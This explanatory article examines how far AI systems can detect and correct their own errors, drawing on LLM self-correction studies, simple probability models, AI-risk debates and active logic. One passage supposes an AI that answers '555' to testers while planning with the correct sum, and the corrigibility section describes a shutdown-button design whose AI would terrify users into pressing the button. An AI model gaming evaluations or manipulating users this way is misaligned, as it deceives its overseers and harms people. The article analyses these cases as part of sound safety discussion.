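# Would an AI system detect its own errors faster than humans, and what limits self-correction?

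## What does it mean for a reasoning system to find and correct its own errors?

Self-correction is when a reasoner, human or machine, finds and fixes a mistake in its own work, as a student might when rechecking a sum. In AI research, the term usually refers more narrowly to an AI system producing an answer, reviewing it, and revising it.

Some writers claim that a generally capable AI, one that can reason about most subjects at least as well as people can, would find mistakes in its own reasoning far faster than people find theirs. The three sources discussed here were all describing systems that nobody had built. Part of the argument is about hardware speed. In a passage of *Superintelligence* (2014) reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 hertz and that of a modern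 microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz, ten million times faster. According to *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an article on the AI safety wiki Arbital, any line of thought that lets people predict a superintelligence's error is also available to the superintelligence, which can then apply the correction itself. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, describes a feedback loop in which an AI improves its pattern recognition, notices inefficiencies in itself, and fixes them, which frees up processing time to notice more.

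Today, researchers can test the claim mostly on language models. A language model (often LLM, for "large language model") is an AI system trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word or fragment of a word is, adds one to the passage, and repeats the process. The same model can continue a maths problem with a solution, then review that solution when given it with a request to look for mistakes.

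A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. It may drop one approach partway through and try another, so it can correct some of its errors before the answer appears. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correction of intermediate steps from "post-hoc" correction, which revises a finished response.

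### Detection, localisation and correction

Error detection is judging that a piece of reasoning contains a mistake, without necessarily knowing where. Error localisation is finding the step or belief at which the reasoning first went wrong. Error correction is replacing the faulty reasoning with correct reasoning. A system can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the next.

Suppose a system multiplies 17 by 24. It writes 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 58, then 340 + 58 = 398. It then checks the answer using the fact that 24 is a multiple of 3, so the product must be too, and its digits must add up to a multiple of 3. The digits of 398 add up to 20, so the answer is wrong and the system has detected an error. But the check doesn't show which of the three lines is wrong, and a system that blamed the final addition would have failed at localisation. If the system instead correctly picks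 out 17 × 4 = 58 but reworks it as 64, it has located the error without correcting it, since the total is now 404 and the right answer is 408.

Correction can also happen without detection. A system that discards its working and starts again may arrive at 408 without judging that 398 was wrong. Li (2026) found what looks like this pattern in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. Li gave three language models 500 school-level word problems each, collected their wrong solutions, and tested detection and correction separately. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8% of them when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10.1% but corrected 29.1%. Both models were well behind the state of the art by 2026, so the percentages don't describe current systems, but they show why a single score for "self-correction" can mislead.

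Knowing where a mistake lies is also different from knowing the right answer. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, reports that the best model in a Google Research test reached only 52.9% accuracy at locating the first mistake in a chain of reasoning. The researchers then supplied the correct location and had a model generate eight new versions of the faulty step, pick one that differed from the original, and continue. This turned more wrong answers into right ones than right into wrong. Li instead gave models their own guesses at the location, and the correction rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku. Li writes that such hints hurt all three models tested, but in the paper's own results the third, DeepSeek, went from 5 corrected errors out of 30 to 8. Li suggests that the guesses may have been poor, or may have tied the models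 to their original reasoning.

### Intrinsic self-correction and external feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a system revises its answer using only its own judgement. The term comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). External feedback is a signal from outside the system. Kamoi and colleagues list many sources of it, including programs that run code, proof assistants (software that checks formal proofs), search engines, stronger models and people. In the multiplication example, the test with the digits is intrinsic, while a calculator's result for 17 × 24 would be external feedback.

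*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points out that gains from external feedback do not necessarily show that a model can recognise its own mistakes. Huang and colleagues re-examined earlier studies that had reported large gains from self-correction, and found that the experimenters had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that arrangement, GPT-3.5's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%, but the experimenters were detecting the errors with the key, and the model only had to try again when it was wrong. When the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its score fell from 75.9% to 74.7% after two rounds of review.

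*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) lists "fine-tuned" correction, in which developers give a model extra training in revising answers, as a third category alongside intrinsic and external correction. It falls awkwardly between the other two. Such a model may have no outside signal when it is used, which makes the revision intrinsic in the sense above, but it can have learned to revise from training data in which somebody else had already marked the right answers.

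Using external feedback is legitimate, and people also rely on colleagues, instruments and calculators. But a comparison between a person with a pencil and an AI with a code interpreter partly measures the interpreter.

### Three kinds of error

How far self-correction can go depends on what sort of error the system has made.

A slip is an error that the system's own methods would expose if it applied them again. For example, a system that can carry digits correctly might carry 1 instead of 2 and write 58 instead of 68. Checking the line again will probably correct the error.

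A systematic error is built into a system's methods. For example, a system that never carries computes 17 × 4 as 48, and if it can only check by redoing the multiplication, it gets 48 again. The repeated agreement may even look like confirmation. To detect the error, the system needs a different method, such as the test with the digits, or a signal from outside.

The remaining kind of error is a wrong standard for what counts as correct. Suppose a system accepts any answer within ten of the true product, when the task requires the exact figure. It can compute 408, compare it with 398, and still accept 398. More arithmetic will not help, because its arithmetic is already right. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, part of the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this to an AI's goals, arguing that an AI that repairs its own flaws will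 do so according to its current idea of what a flaw is.

This division sorts errors by what it would take to expose them, while Li sorts them by content into mistakes of calculation, logic, and problem setup. Errors of the same type in Li's scheme can fall into different categories here, since a mistake in calculation can be a single lapse or a fixed habit.

### What "faster" can mean

Four quantities are easy to confuse. Time to detection is how long the system takes, from the start of checking, to judge that something is wrong. Resources per check are the time, computing power or money that one review uses. The share of errors caught is the proportion of real mistakes that the checking flags. The number of false alarms is how many times a check marks correct reasoning as wrong.

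A system can easily do well on some of these by doing badly on the others. If it marks every solution as wrong, it catches all its errors instantly and with almost no computation. Li's detection figures cover only wrong solutions, so they don't show how often GPT-3.5 would also have marked a correct one as wrong. Even rare false alarms add up in long pieces of reasoning. If a check wrongly flags 1% of sound steps, then in a 1,000-step argument with a single mistake it will flag about ten sound steps and at most one bad one, and a person or another system has to examine each.

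False alarms can also put a ceiling on accuracy that no amount of further checking will lift. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model repeated review with two constant probabilities. In each round the system ends up with a right answer again, having started from a right one, with probability CL, and turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability CS. If A is the share of answers that are right before a round, the share afterwards is

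CL × A + CS × (1 − A).

Over many rounds, accuracy settles at CS / (1 − CL + CS), wherever it started. If a system keeps 95% of its right answers and corrects 20% of its wrong ones in each round, the limit is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%. Accuracy rises towards 80% if it began at 60%, and falls towards 80% if it began at 90%. Running the rounds faster gets the system to 80% sooner but doesn't raise the limit. Accuracy climbs to 100% only if the system never spoils a right answer (CL = 1) and corrects at least some wrong ones. In the studies that Huang and colleagues criticised, the answer key kept right answers from being spoiled. Yang and colleagues tested their formula over five rounds of intrinsic self-correction, on eight models and eight sets of questions, and report a close fit. They do not claim that it covers external feedback or the long chains of thought that reasoning models produce.

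For time to detection, an even simpler model is enough to show what speed can and cannot buy. Suppose that one check takes time c, and that each check catches the error with probability h, independently of all the others. The average number of checks needed is then 1/h. (Call that average N. The first check always happens, and with probability 1 − h the system is back where it began, so N = 1 + (1 − h)N, which gives N = 1/h.) The expected time to detection is therefore

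c / h.

| Checker | Time per check (c) | Chance of catching the error (h) | Expected time to detection (c/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 minutes | 50% | 120 minutes |
| Fast machine, weak check | 1 minute | 1% | 100 minutes |
| Fast machine, blind check | 1 minute | 0% | never |

The machine with the weak check is sixty times faster per check but finds the error only twenty minutes sooner on average. If its chance of catching the error on each check fell below about 0.83%, the person would be faster on average. Actual times vary widely around these averages. After one hour, the person has a 50% chance of having caught the error and the machine about 45%. After 100 minutes, the machine still has a 37% chance of having missed it. Reducing c, even by a factor of a million, does not help the blind machine.

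Running copies in parallel finds the error sooner but uses more machine time in total. A hundred copies of the weak-check machine have about a 63% chance of catching the error within the first minute, and they take about 1.6 minutes on average. That amounts to roughly 158 machine-minutes, against 100 for a single machine, because some of the checks in the successful round are redundant.

The two parts of the original claim concern different variables in the formula. Bostrom's comparison of neurons with processors is a reason to expect c to be small. Arbital's argument, if it holds, is a reason to expect h to be nonzero for any error that a human could have predicted. A case for fast self-correction requires both a small c and a nonzero h.

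It also depends on the checks being nearly independent, which is the model's weakest assumption. Suppose the system in the multiplication example had written 17 × 4 = 65, for a total of 405. The digits of 405 add up to 9, a multiple of 3, so the wrong answer passes the test every time. The figure of 1.6 minutes therefore does not apply to a hundred copies running that same test. When later checks tend to miss what earlier ones missed, the true expected time is longer than c/h, and it can be infinite even if the check catches many other errors.

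## Why might a generally capable AI find its errors faster than people do?

The argument for fast self-correction has four premises. An AI could take each step of reasoning faster than a person, keep an exact record of its steps, and run many copies of itself to check them. It would also have abilities so general that a false belief would keep causing problems somewhere in its work. Speed and copies mainly affect how long checking takes, while general ability affects whether it succeeds, and exact records affect both slightly.

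### Speed, records, copies and general ability

Faster steps reduce c, the time per check, but don't change h, the chance of catching the error. Yudkowsky briefly mentions speed in a September 2021 written debate with Ngo, a fellow AI researcher, hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. He says existing chess programs would beat even an animal that had evolved to play chess, because chips run faster than neurons and calculate with less noise. He adds that this isn't a generally reliable argument about what AIs can do. Lower noise, a separate advantage from speed, leaves fewer slips to find but doesn't reduce systematic errors.

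Exact records help mostly with locating an error. A person who reaches an absurd conclusion on Friday may not remember an assumption from Monday, while a system with a complete log can look it up. But the system has to be able to use the log. In the same debate, Ngo imagines an AI that reasons powerfully for hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it in long-term memory. Such an AI might lose track of its task even with all its notes saved.

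Copies of an AI can divide the work of checking an argument as well as repeat it. If a hundred copies each check ten steps of a 1,000-step argument, they can finish in about a hundredth of the time one copy would need, provided that each step can be judged separately. But some errors can only be found by comparing steps. If a word means one thing at step 200 and something slightly different at step 700, every copy could approve its own ten steps and the argument would still be wrong.

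The remaining factor is general ability, on which most of the argument about h depends. Yudkowsky compares it to driving. He says it would be very hard to build a system that drives red cars well but is nowhere near being able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have too much in common. Similarly, a system that can add 221 and 223 has nearly everything it needs to add 222 and 222, so if it held a false belief about the second sum, it would already have most of the skill needed to expose the error. Ngo worries that people who don't know how different abilities work will tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agrees that this can happen, since someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

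### Why it would be hard to believe that 222 + 222 = 555

Yudkowsky has also made this point by asking why it would be hard to make a generally capable AI that believed 222 + 222 = 555. He uses the example as an analogy for making an AI accept correction from its developers, which he thinks is about as awkward to train into a capable system as a single exception to arithmetic. The post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly compares the difficulty of damaging an AI's ability to steer towards its goals with the difficulty of damaging its probabilities. Only the part about beliefs is relevant to this section.

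The trouble starts with the neighbouring sums. Ordinary addition gives

223 + 223 = 446.

But 223 is 222 + 1, so the false belief gives

223 + 223 = 222 + 222 + 1 + 1 = 555 + 2 = 557.

The system now has 446 = 557. Subtracting 446 from both sides leaves 0 = 111, and dividing by 111 leaves 0 = 1. Multiplying both sides by any number makes that number equal to zero, so all numbers are equal and the system can "prove" any sum. Many other routes lead to the same result. For instance, four 111s make 444, but adding them in pairs gives 222 + 222, which the system evaluates as 555.

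There are ways to avoid the contradiction. One is to define "+" as ordinary addition with a special exception for 222 + 222. That operation is perfectly consistent, but it breaks the rule that lets people group numbers as they please:

(221 + 1) + 222 = 555, while 221 + (1 + 222) = 444.

Nobody could count apples with it, because the number of apples in three piles doesn't depend on which two piles someone pushes together first.

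A neater escape is to do arithmetic on a clock with 111 hours. Both 444 and 555 are multiples of 111, so they are the same hour on that clock, and 222 + 222 = 555 is true. It is also true that 0 = 111, so the step that divides by 111 is no longer allowed because it would be dividing by zero. But this system can't be used to tell 111 apples from none, so ruling out the equation takes both consistency and a need to count things.

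People who answered Yudkowsky's question online described pressure from both evidence and consistency. One of them argued that an AI that learns from what it observes will eventually put 222 things beside another 222 and find 444. Anyone who wants it to keep believing that 222 + 222 = 555 must therefore build something that shields the belief from the AI's ordinary learning, and must then protect that shield too. The same person added that an AI that looks for general principles will notice that the belief fits badly with 2 + 2 = 4 and 111 + 111 = 222, and may run experiments to settle the matter.

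Others expected the AI to go around the belief. Addition is so useful that an AI stuck with a broken version would invent a working one and use that. Suppose that its designers have somehow forced its "+" to give 555 for this one pair. To add n and m, it can compute 4n + 4m and divide the answer by 4. For 222 and 222, that means adding 888 and 888 to get 1,776, and a quarter of 1,776 is 444. The exception never comes into play, because 222 isn't a multiple of 4. (The AI does have to work out 4 × 222 from its multiplication tables. If it added 222 to itself, it would run into the exception again.)

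The AI might also keep giving the wrong answer, but only in conversation. It could conclude that people treat this question as a memory test, reply "555" whenever they ask, and use 444 in all its plans. Anyone who tested it by asking would record an uncorrected error, even though the AI had already corrected the belief it acts on. It could also do the reverse and give the right answer in conversation while still planning with the wrong one.

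This argument assumes that the AI has a single, connected understanding of arithmetic. One reply pointed out that GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, had no concept of arithmetic to tamper with. A programmer could add a line of code that returned 555 for 222 + 222, but this would just bypass the model. To detect a conflict, a system must recognise the same question in different forms, such as the sum in words or a story in which Alice and Bob have 222 apples each. A system that had memorised the answer to each form separately could answer 555 to one and 444 to another without registering the contradiction.

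Finding out how well connected a given system's knowledge is requires testing it. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that he would have liked to predict that GPT-4, then unreleased, might learn to answer 27 × 18 without learning to find the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. He held back because Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, was already some evidence that the two abilities are closely connected.

The claim is about what happens by default. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate with Ngo, writes that generic training tends to produce true beliefs and that making an exception takes deliberate work. No one in the debate claims that the false belief is impossible. Yudkowsky allows that people with much better methods could build even a superintelligence that thinks 2 + 2 = 5, and another respondent said that the 222 case would be easy for anyone who already had the technology for general AI.

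### Which beliefs come under pressure

Arithmetic is close to the best possible case for self-correction, because a capable system uses it constantly and can test it cheaply. A rough calculation shows how much depends on those two facts. Suppose that a system relies on a belief u times a day, and that a share t of those uses yields a result that it can compare with something else it knows and that would reveal a conflict. Conflicts then turn up u × t times a day, and the average wait for the first is

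1 / (u × t) days.

Faster hardware can raise u, but it doesn't by itself raise t.

Speed helps a great deal in finding a mistake in a single sum, such as 222 + 222. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A bookkeeper who added 500 random pairs a day would come across this one about once in 1,620 days, while a machine that added a million pairs a second would come across it roughly once a second. Each would still need to check the total another way, such as by counting or regrouping, to notice the mistake.

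An AI might have a false belief about what a drug does to the liver after five years. If it thinks a million times faster than a doctor, it can reread all the existing trials in an afternoon. But if they don't settle the question, it has to wait five years for new results, as people do. A wrong birth year for a minor medieval abbot may never be used in any calculation, in which case u is close to zero and the mistake can last indefinitely.

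Soares makes a related point using the example of a maze. A person's mental map of a maze is accurate only to the extent that they base it on observations of the real walls. They may leave distant regions blank because it's dark and their time is limited. An AI with limited time would also have reason to leave parts of its own map unchecked, however good its methods were for the parts it checked.

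A conflict between beliefs shows that something has to change, but not which belief is wrong. A reasoner can reject 222 + 222 = 555 because it conflicts with so many other sums. But if designers protect a false belief from revision, a consistent reasoner may change its other conclusions to fit. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* gives an example from attempts to design an AI that lets people press a shutdown button. One proposed design turned out to be equivalent to an AI that believes nobody can ever press the button. That AI has a reason to terrify its user into pressing the button whenever something goes wrong, because if every setback leads to a press, and a press is impossible, then setbacks can't happen. The reasoning is valid, so improving it only makes the AI act more thoroughly on the false premise.

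The 222 example therefore supports a narrower conclusion than some people draw from it. A capable AI would probably correct false beliefs that it often uses and can easily test, perhaps very quickly. It would be much less likely to correct those that it rarely uses or that are hard to test.

### Would a capable AI notice that it was overconfident?

Overconfidence is a test of that conclusion because it affects a system's judgements in general rather than one fact. A system is overconfident if it gives its claims probabilities that are too high. For example, it might say it is 90% sure of each of 200 predictions, but only 140 (70%) come true.

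In an online argument about AI risk, one participant said that no AI capable enough to be dangerous would stay overconfident for long, because it would notice the problem after a few bad experiences and work out how to compensate. The correction takes almost no work, since the system can simply lower whatever confidence it would have stated. For example, it could relabel its 90% predictions as 70%.

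He also thought that general overconfidence would hinder an AI in the work that makes it dangerous, which is building more advanced AI. That work takes a long series of decisions about what to try next, and a researcher, human or machine, who was always too sure of its ideas would repeatedly waste effort on ones that fail.

Twenty outcomes can be enough to raise a strong suspicion that a system is overconfident. Out of 20 predictions made at 90% confidence, a well-calibrated system would get two wrong on average. A system whose real success rate is 70% would average six wrong, and a well-calibrated one would get that many or more wrong only about 1% of the time. Relabelling its 200 predictions at 70% would let the overconfident system detect that about 60 of them are wrong, but not locate them.

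His main opponent agreed that the first dangerous AIs would probably notice their overconfidence. But he doubted that they could always fix it without getting worse at something else, and pointed out that the most successful people are mostly not the best calibrated. The reply was that this pattern probably reflects how people are selected for success, and that simply lowering confidence doesn't weaken any other ability.

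The two also discussed what it would take for an AI to meet Arbital's standard of epistemic efficiency, making no errors that a given observer could systematically predict. The opponent described how an AI could collect past cases with known results, test itself on them to find its biases, and build a model that corrects its future estimates. It could do this, for example, when estimating how likely a patient with crushing chest pain is to have a raised level of troponin, a protein that doctors measure when they suspect a heart attack.

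He expected the procedure to fall short in three situations:

- The truth is more expensive for the AI to observe than for people, for instance because the task depends on visual or spatial perception and the AI's is worse than theirs.
- People can spot a troublesome subgroup of cases from less data. They might see it at a glance in an animated heat map that the AI can draw but can't read well.
- The AI could have tested itself but never spent the resources, and then the world changes and a neglected subject suddenly matters to many decisions at once.

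He gave "maybe 30%" odds that the first AIs capable of dangerous things, such as building a more capable successor or carrying out major biological engineering, would have much worse sample efficiency than people. Such AIs would need many more examples to learn the same lesson, and so would be much worse at learning from their mistakes. The figure is a personal guess, and he offered no calculation for it.

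The defender of quick correction accepted that an AI might predict badly in areas with little data. He found it implausible that an AI would be overconfident across the board and stay that way even where feedback was plentiful. That seems right, but the worst mistakes may well occur where feedback is scarce. Suppose an AI rates each of its actions as 99.9% safe when the true figure is 99%, so that it underestimates the risk tenfold. It still has a 37% chance of taking a hundred such actions without an accident, and each safe action will seem to confirm its estimate. If the first accident is catastrophic, the AI may have no chance to correct the estimate afterwards.

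Another crux is whether the AI keeps learning while in use. A third participant argued that current language models are already overconfident and that their successors probably will be too. The defender answered that current models mostly lack continued learning, and that once he imagined models that had it, today's overconfidence seemed a much poorer guide. The third participant doubted that developers would make even an easy fix. He said that Grok's praise of Hitler was a far simpler flaw than overconfidence, yet Elon Musk's company xAI had failed to stop its chatbot from doing it. But the Grok example is evidence about what developers correct, and the defender's claim was about an AI correcting itself.

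The appeal to future systems may be reasonable, but it makes the view hard to test. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* complains that, in arguments about AI goals, pessimists count a model's behaviour as evidence when it fits their theory but say the theory was only ever about superintelligence when it doesn't. People who believe in rapid self-correction could explain away every uncorrected error in the same way. They could make their view easier to test by saying in advance which errors a system with a given level of ability should catch, and how much feedback it should need.

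Another participant thought that AIs able to take over the world would probably cope with their own overconfidence, but that weaker AIs would come first and help shape the conditions in which stronger ones appear. For example, an AI might be capable enough to build a superintelligence but wrongly sure that the result would serve its goals. It could find the mistake eventually, but by then it would already have acted.

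### There are always harder problems

Some critics think that even a superintelligent AI, one far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, would keep making mistakes, because there would always be a harder problem for it to attempt. Their argument depends on the difference between knowing facts and knowing how to do something. People learn practical skills largely by trying, failing and adjusting, and much of what they can read in books began as a record of such attempts. When an AI tries something radically new, no such record exists, so it has to learn from its own failures. One critic who makes this argument thinks a superintelligence could be dangerous both on purpose and by accident, for example by botching a physics experiment that nobody else understood.

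The premise about harder problems is hard to dispute, but it tells us little about how quickly an AI would find its errors. A strong chess player who always faces equally strong opponents may lose as often as a beginner who always faces beginners. Likewise, an AI that kept choosing problems at the edge of its ability could keep making mistakes at the same rate while becoming much quicker at finding them. It might have long since stopped making mistakes on the problems it used to get wrong.

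One respondent replied that book knowledge reduces the amount of failure needed, which is why schools are worth having. He suspected that existing data already contain enough information to work out how to do many things nobody has tried. He also doubted that an AI would have to work at the edge of its ability to be dangerous. The problem it had to solve might be one that a person could solve with a thousand years to think and a hundred simultaneous first attempts, only one of which had to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time. The AI would have to survive its failures but wouldn't need to learn from them. The 95% figure would be much lower if all the attempts relied on the same mistaken assumption.

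Another respondent predicted that mistakes would almost disappear above some very high level of intelligence. He expected such an AI to learn by fitting simulations to its data. A simulation can contain millions of parts with the same settings, so fitting it takes far less data than fitting a model in which every part has its own settings. If five numbers describe one water molecule, the same five describe a million of them. The AI could then use its simulation of atoms to build a model of molecules that needs less computation, use that to simulate cells, and continue up to people and societies.

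The respondent said this holds only if the real world has the same structure as the simulation. If the AI has that structure wrong, it can find out only from an observation outside the simulation. He also made an exception for AIs more intelligent than the one running the simulation, because accurately simulating such an AI would mean building it.

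## Why can a reasoner not simply check everything it believes?

A system can hold two contradictory beliefs for years, even if it uses both every day. Suppose a clinic's booking system holds that Dr Shah works only on Tuesdays, and also that she runs the skin clinic every Friday. It uses the first belief to book her Tuesday patients and the second to fill the Friday clinic. The conflict has no effect until some task, such as arranging cover for her holiday, requires both at once.

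No finite reasoner, including an AI system, can work out all the consequences of what it believes, because any set of beliefs has endlessly many consequences and each takes time to derive. Philosophers call a reasoner logically omniscient if it believes everything that follows from its beliefs.

Speed alone doesn't let a reasoner check all its beliefs for contradictions, because there are too many combinations to test. A system with 10,000 beliefs that could test a billion combinations per second would get through all the pairs, about 50 million, in a twentieth of a second, and all the groups of three in under three minutes. Groups of five would take 26 years. For groups of ten, even a machine a million times faster would need about 87 billion years, roughly six times the age of the universe. Some contradictions appear only when ten beliefs are checked together. For example, a system might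 believe that Ann is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cal, and so on through ten people to Jo, who is older than Ann. These ten beliefs can't all be true, but any nine of them are consistent.

A sensible system could instead try to sort the ten people by age, and it would run into the loop almost immediately. But this shortcut depends on the simple structure of rankings, and nobody knows one that works for every kind of contradiction.

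### Changing one's mind without new evidence

In standard probability theory, anything that follows from logic or arithmetic alone has a probability of 100%, and anything they rule out has a probability of 0%. A reasoner who met this standard could never be unsure whether 2,047 is prime. The British statistician I. J. Good thought this was too strict for people and machines that have to calculate. He allowed a reasoner's probabilities to change through thinking, without new evidence, and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". For example, a chess program's estimate of the probability that White will win changes as the program looks further ahead, even though the whole position was on the board from the start.

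The number 2,047 shows how far such a probability can move. About 13% of the numbers between 1,000 and 3,000 are prime, so 13% is a reasonable starting probability that 2,047 is prime. The reasoner can see at a glance that 2,047 doesn't divide by 2, 3 or 5, and about 49% of the numbers in that range that pass this test are prime. The reasoner then tries 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. None of them divides 2,047, so the probability rises to about 77%. Next the reasoner tries 23 and finds that 23 × 89 = 2,047, which drops the probability to zero.

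The reasoner was most confident just before it found out it was wrong. Its reasoning up to then was sound, because most numbers that pass as many checks as 2,047 did are prime.

A well-known objection to being unsure about arithmetic is that it can lead a person to accept a certain loss, which is irrational on the usual view. Someone who is 77% sure that 2,047 is prime should be willing to pay up to 77 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is, but 2,047 is 23 × 89, so the ticket can't pay out. The philosopher Ian Hacking answered this objection in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967) by replacing what is logically possible with, roughly, what a person doesn't yet know to be false. In this sense, 2,047 could still be prime for someone who hasn't tried dividing it by 23. A bookmaker who has done no more arithmetic than the customer can't deliberately pick out the losing ticket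 either. Hacking also pointed out that a person can know two premises and the rule that leads from them to a conclusion, but not know the conclusion because they have never put the premises together.

### Noticing a contradiction takes time

Standard logic leaves out the time it takes to combine premises. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, compare standard logic to a tray that collects every conclusion a reasoner will ever reach, with no record of when each was reached. If the premises conflict, every possible statement ends up in the tray, just as accepting 222 + 222 = 555 let a system "prove" any sum.

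They proposed a "step-logic" instead, which grew into a family of systems called active logics. At each step, the reasoner draws only the conclusions that follow from its beliefs at the previous step by a single application of a rule. One rule is modus ponens, which derives "B" from "A" and "if A then B". Another copies existing beliefs forward to the next step. A third detects and records direct contradictions, where a statement and its negation are both held at the same step. After that, the copying rule no longer carries either statement forward.

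Here is a short example that follows these rules. It leaves out the system's clock and its notes about what it did not know.

1. The system believes that the freezer is on, that if the freezer is on then the air inside is below zero, and that if the air inside is below zero then the peas are frozen. It has also just observed that the peas are not frozen.
2. It concludes that the air inside is below zero.
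3. It concludes that the peas are frozen. It now holds a statement and its negation.
4. It notes the contradiction at step 3, but still holds both statements.
5. It copies neither statement forward. But it still believes that the air is below zero and that this means frozen peas, so it concludes again that the peas are frozen.

The beliefs at step 1 are already inconsistent, but the system doesn't have both contradictory statements until step 3 or detect the contradiction until step 4. If the chain from the freezer to the peas had 50 links instead of two, the system would need 48 more steps to detect it.

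The result at step 5 is also wrong. The system has dropped its observation and kept the conclusion that the observation refuted, because it can rederive only the conclusion. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis acknowledge that blocking the two contradictory statements isn't enough when other beliefs support them, and that the reasoner then has to trace the contradiction back to the beliefs that produced it.

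The rules work better in their own example, in which a man decides whether he has a brother. He believes something that implies he has one, such as that his parents have two sons, but hasn't yet drawn that conclusion. Meanwhile, he reasons that he would know if he had a brother, finds that a moment ago he knew of none, and concludes that he has none. Once both conclusions have been drawn, the system drops them because they contradict each other. It then restores the conclusion that he has a brother, which the belief about the two sons still supports, but not the opposite conclusion, which depended on what he hadn't known at an earlier moment.

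A reasoner may never notice some of its contradictions. Suppose a system believes that the peas are frozen if the freezer is on, that they are frozen if the freezer is not on, and that they are not frozen. These can't all be true. But if the system has no belief about whether the freezer is on, it can't apply modus ponens to either conditional, so it never derives "the peas are frozen". Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis accept that a hidden contradiction may remain indefinitely, since they want to model what a reasoner actually does with its time. An introduction to the subject, University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind*, suggests thinking of a step as perhaps a tenth of a second. If steps were a million times shorter, the system would notice the first contradiction about the peas in under a microsecond, but it would still never notice this one.

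More rules would expose more contradictions, but they would also produce more conclusions to store and process. The simplest step-logic derived only tautologies, statements that are true because of their form, such as "if it rains, it rains". When Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis ran it on an IBM PC-AT, a 1980s desktop computer, it produced so many tautologies within a few steps that the program slowed severely. *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world* (Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues, 2007) reports significant practical success with a later version, a reasoning engine called the active logic machine, though this is the developers' own assessment.

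Even when a reasoner notices a contradiction, it may do better to leave it alone. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis use the example of Dudley, who has to save Nell from an approaching train. Every second he spends thinking leaves him less time to act, so if he finds a contradiction in his beliefs on the way, he may be right to put it aside.

### Which checks are worth their cost

Dudley has to weigh the benefits of more thinking against its drawbacks. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, built a program that made this kind of judgement while playing the board game Othello. According to Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, Good had already proposed something similar for chess programs in 1968.

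Russell and Wefald's central concept is the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in a decision from performing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all that computing. When no available computation has a positive value, the reasoner should stop thinking and act.

For a perfect check, one that always finds and fixes an error if there is one, the calculation is short. If a belief has a probability p of being wrong, an error would cost L, and the check costs k, then the value of checking is

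p × L − k.

Suppose that the clinic's system can check any record at a cost of 5.

| Record | Chance of an error | Cost of an error | Expected saving | Cost of the check | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's drug allergy | 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Patient's middle name | 20% | 10 | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The system should check the allergy and not the middle name, even though the allergy is almost certainly right and the middle name is twenty times as likely to be wrong. If it holds 1,000 middle names, about 200 of them contain errors, and checking them all would cost 5,000 to save 2,000. An auditor who counted 200 uncorrected errors might think the system was bad at self-correction, even though leaving them was sensible.

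A system that checked whatever it was most unsure about would check the middle name before the allergy, even though the allergy check is more useful. By the standard measure of information, checking the middle name yields about 0.72 bits and checking the allergy about 0.08. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives the exact conditions under which information gained and value to the decision agree.

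Fast hardware helps by reducing what the system gives up to run a check. If that fell from 5 to 0.5, the middle names would be worth checking too, for an average gain of 1.5 each. But what the system gives up includes whatever else it could have done with the time, so a machine that is a thousand times faster and has a thousand times as much to do still has to choose what to check.

The formula also depends on the system's estimate of p. If the system estimates that an allergy record has a 0.1% chance of being wrong when the true figure is 1%, it will calculate that checking saves only 1 on average and will skip the check. It then loses an average of 5 per record compared with a system that uses the true rate. An overconfident system therefore does fewer of the checks that could reveal its overconfidence.

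A system that looks only one step ahead can also check too little. Suppose that checking the allergy takes two stages, each of which subtracts 2 from the payoff. The first retrieves the original paper form and the second compares it with the record. Retrieving the form has no benefit by itself, so a system that evaluates only the next stage calculates a loss of 2 and never starts, even though completing both stages would gain 10 − 4 = 6. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever a one-step-ahead policy would carry out a computation, the optimal policy would too. The reverse doesn't hold, and the one-step policy often stops far too early. Russell and Wefald had already shown that the one-step assumption doesn't hold in general. Their Othello program still soundly beat one that used alpha-beta search, a standard method that skips moves that can't affect the choice, while examining significantly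 fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which positions to examine.

Optimal checking is also limited. Hay and colleagues show that the average number of computations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost to each computation. Perfect information about the allergy is worth 10, so if each computation loses 5, an optimal system runs at most two on average. An individual case can take many more if the evidence keeps changing direction.

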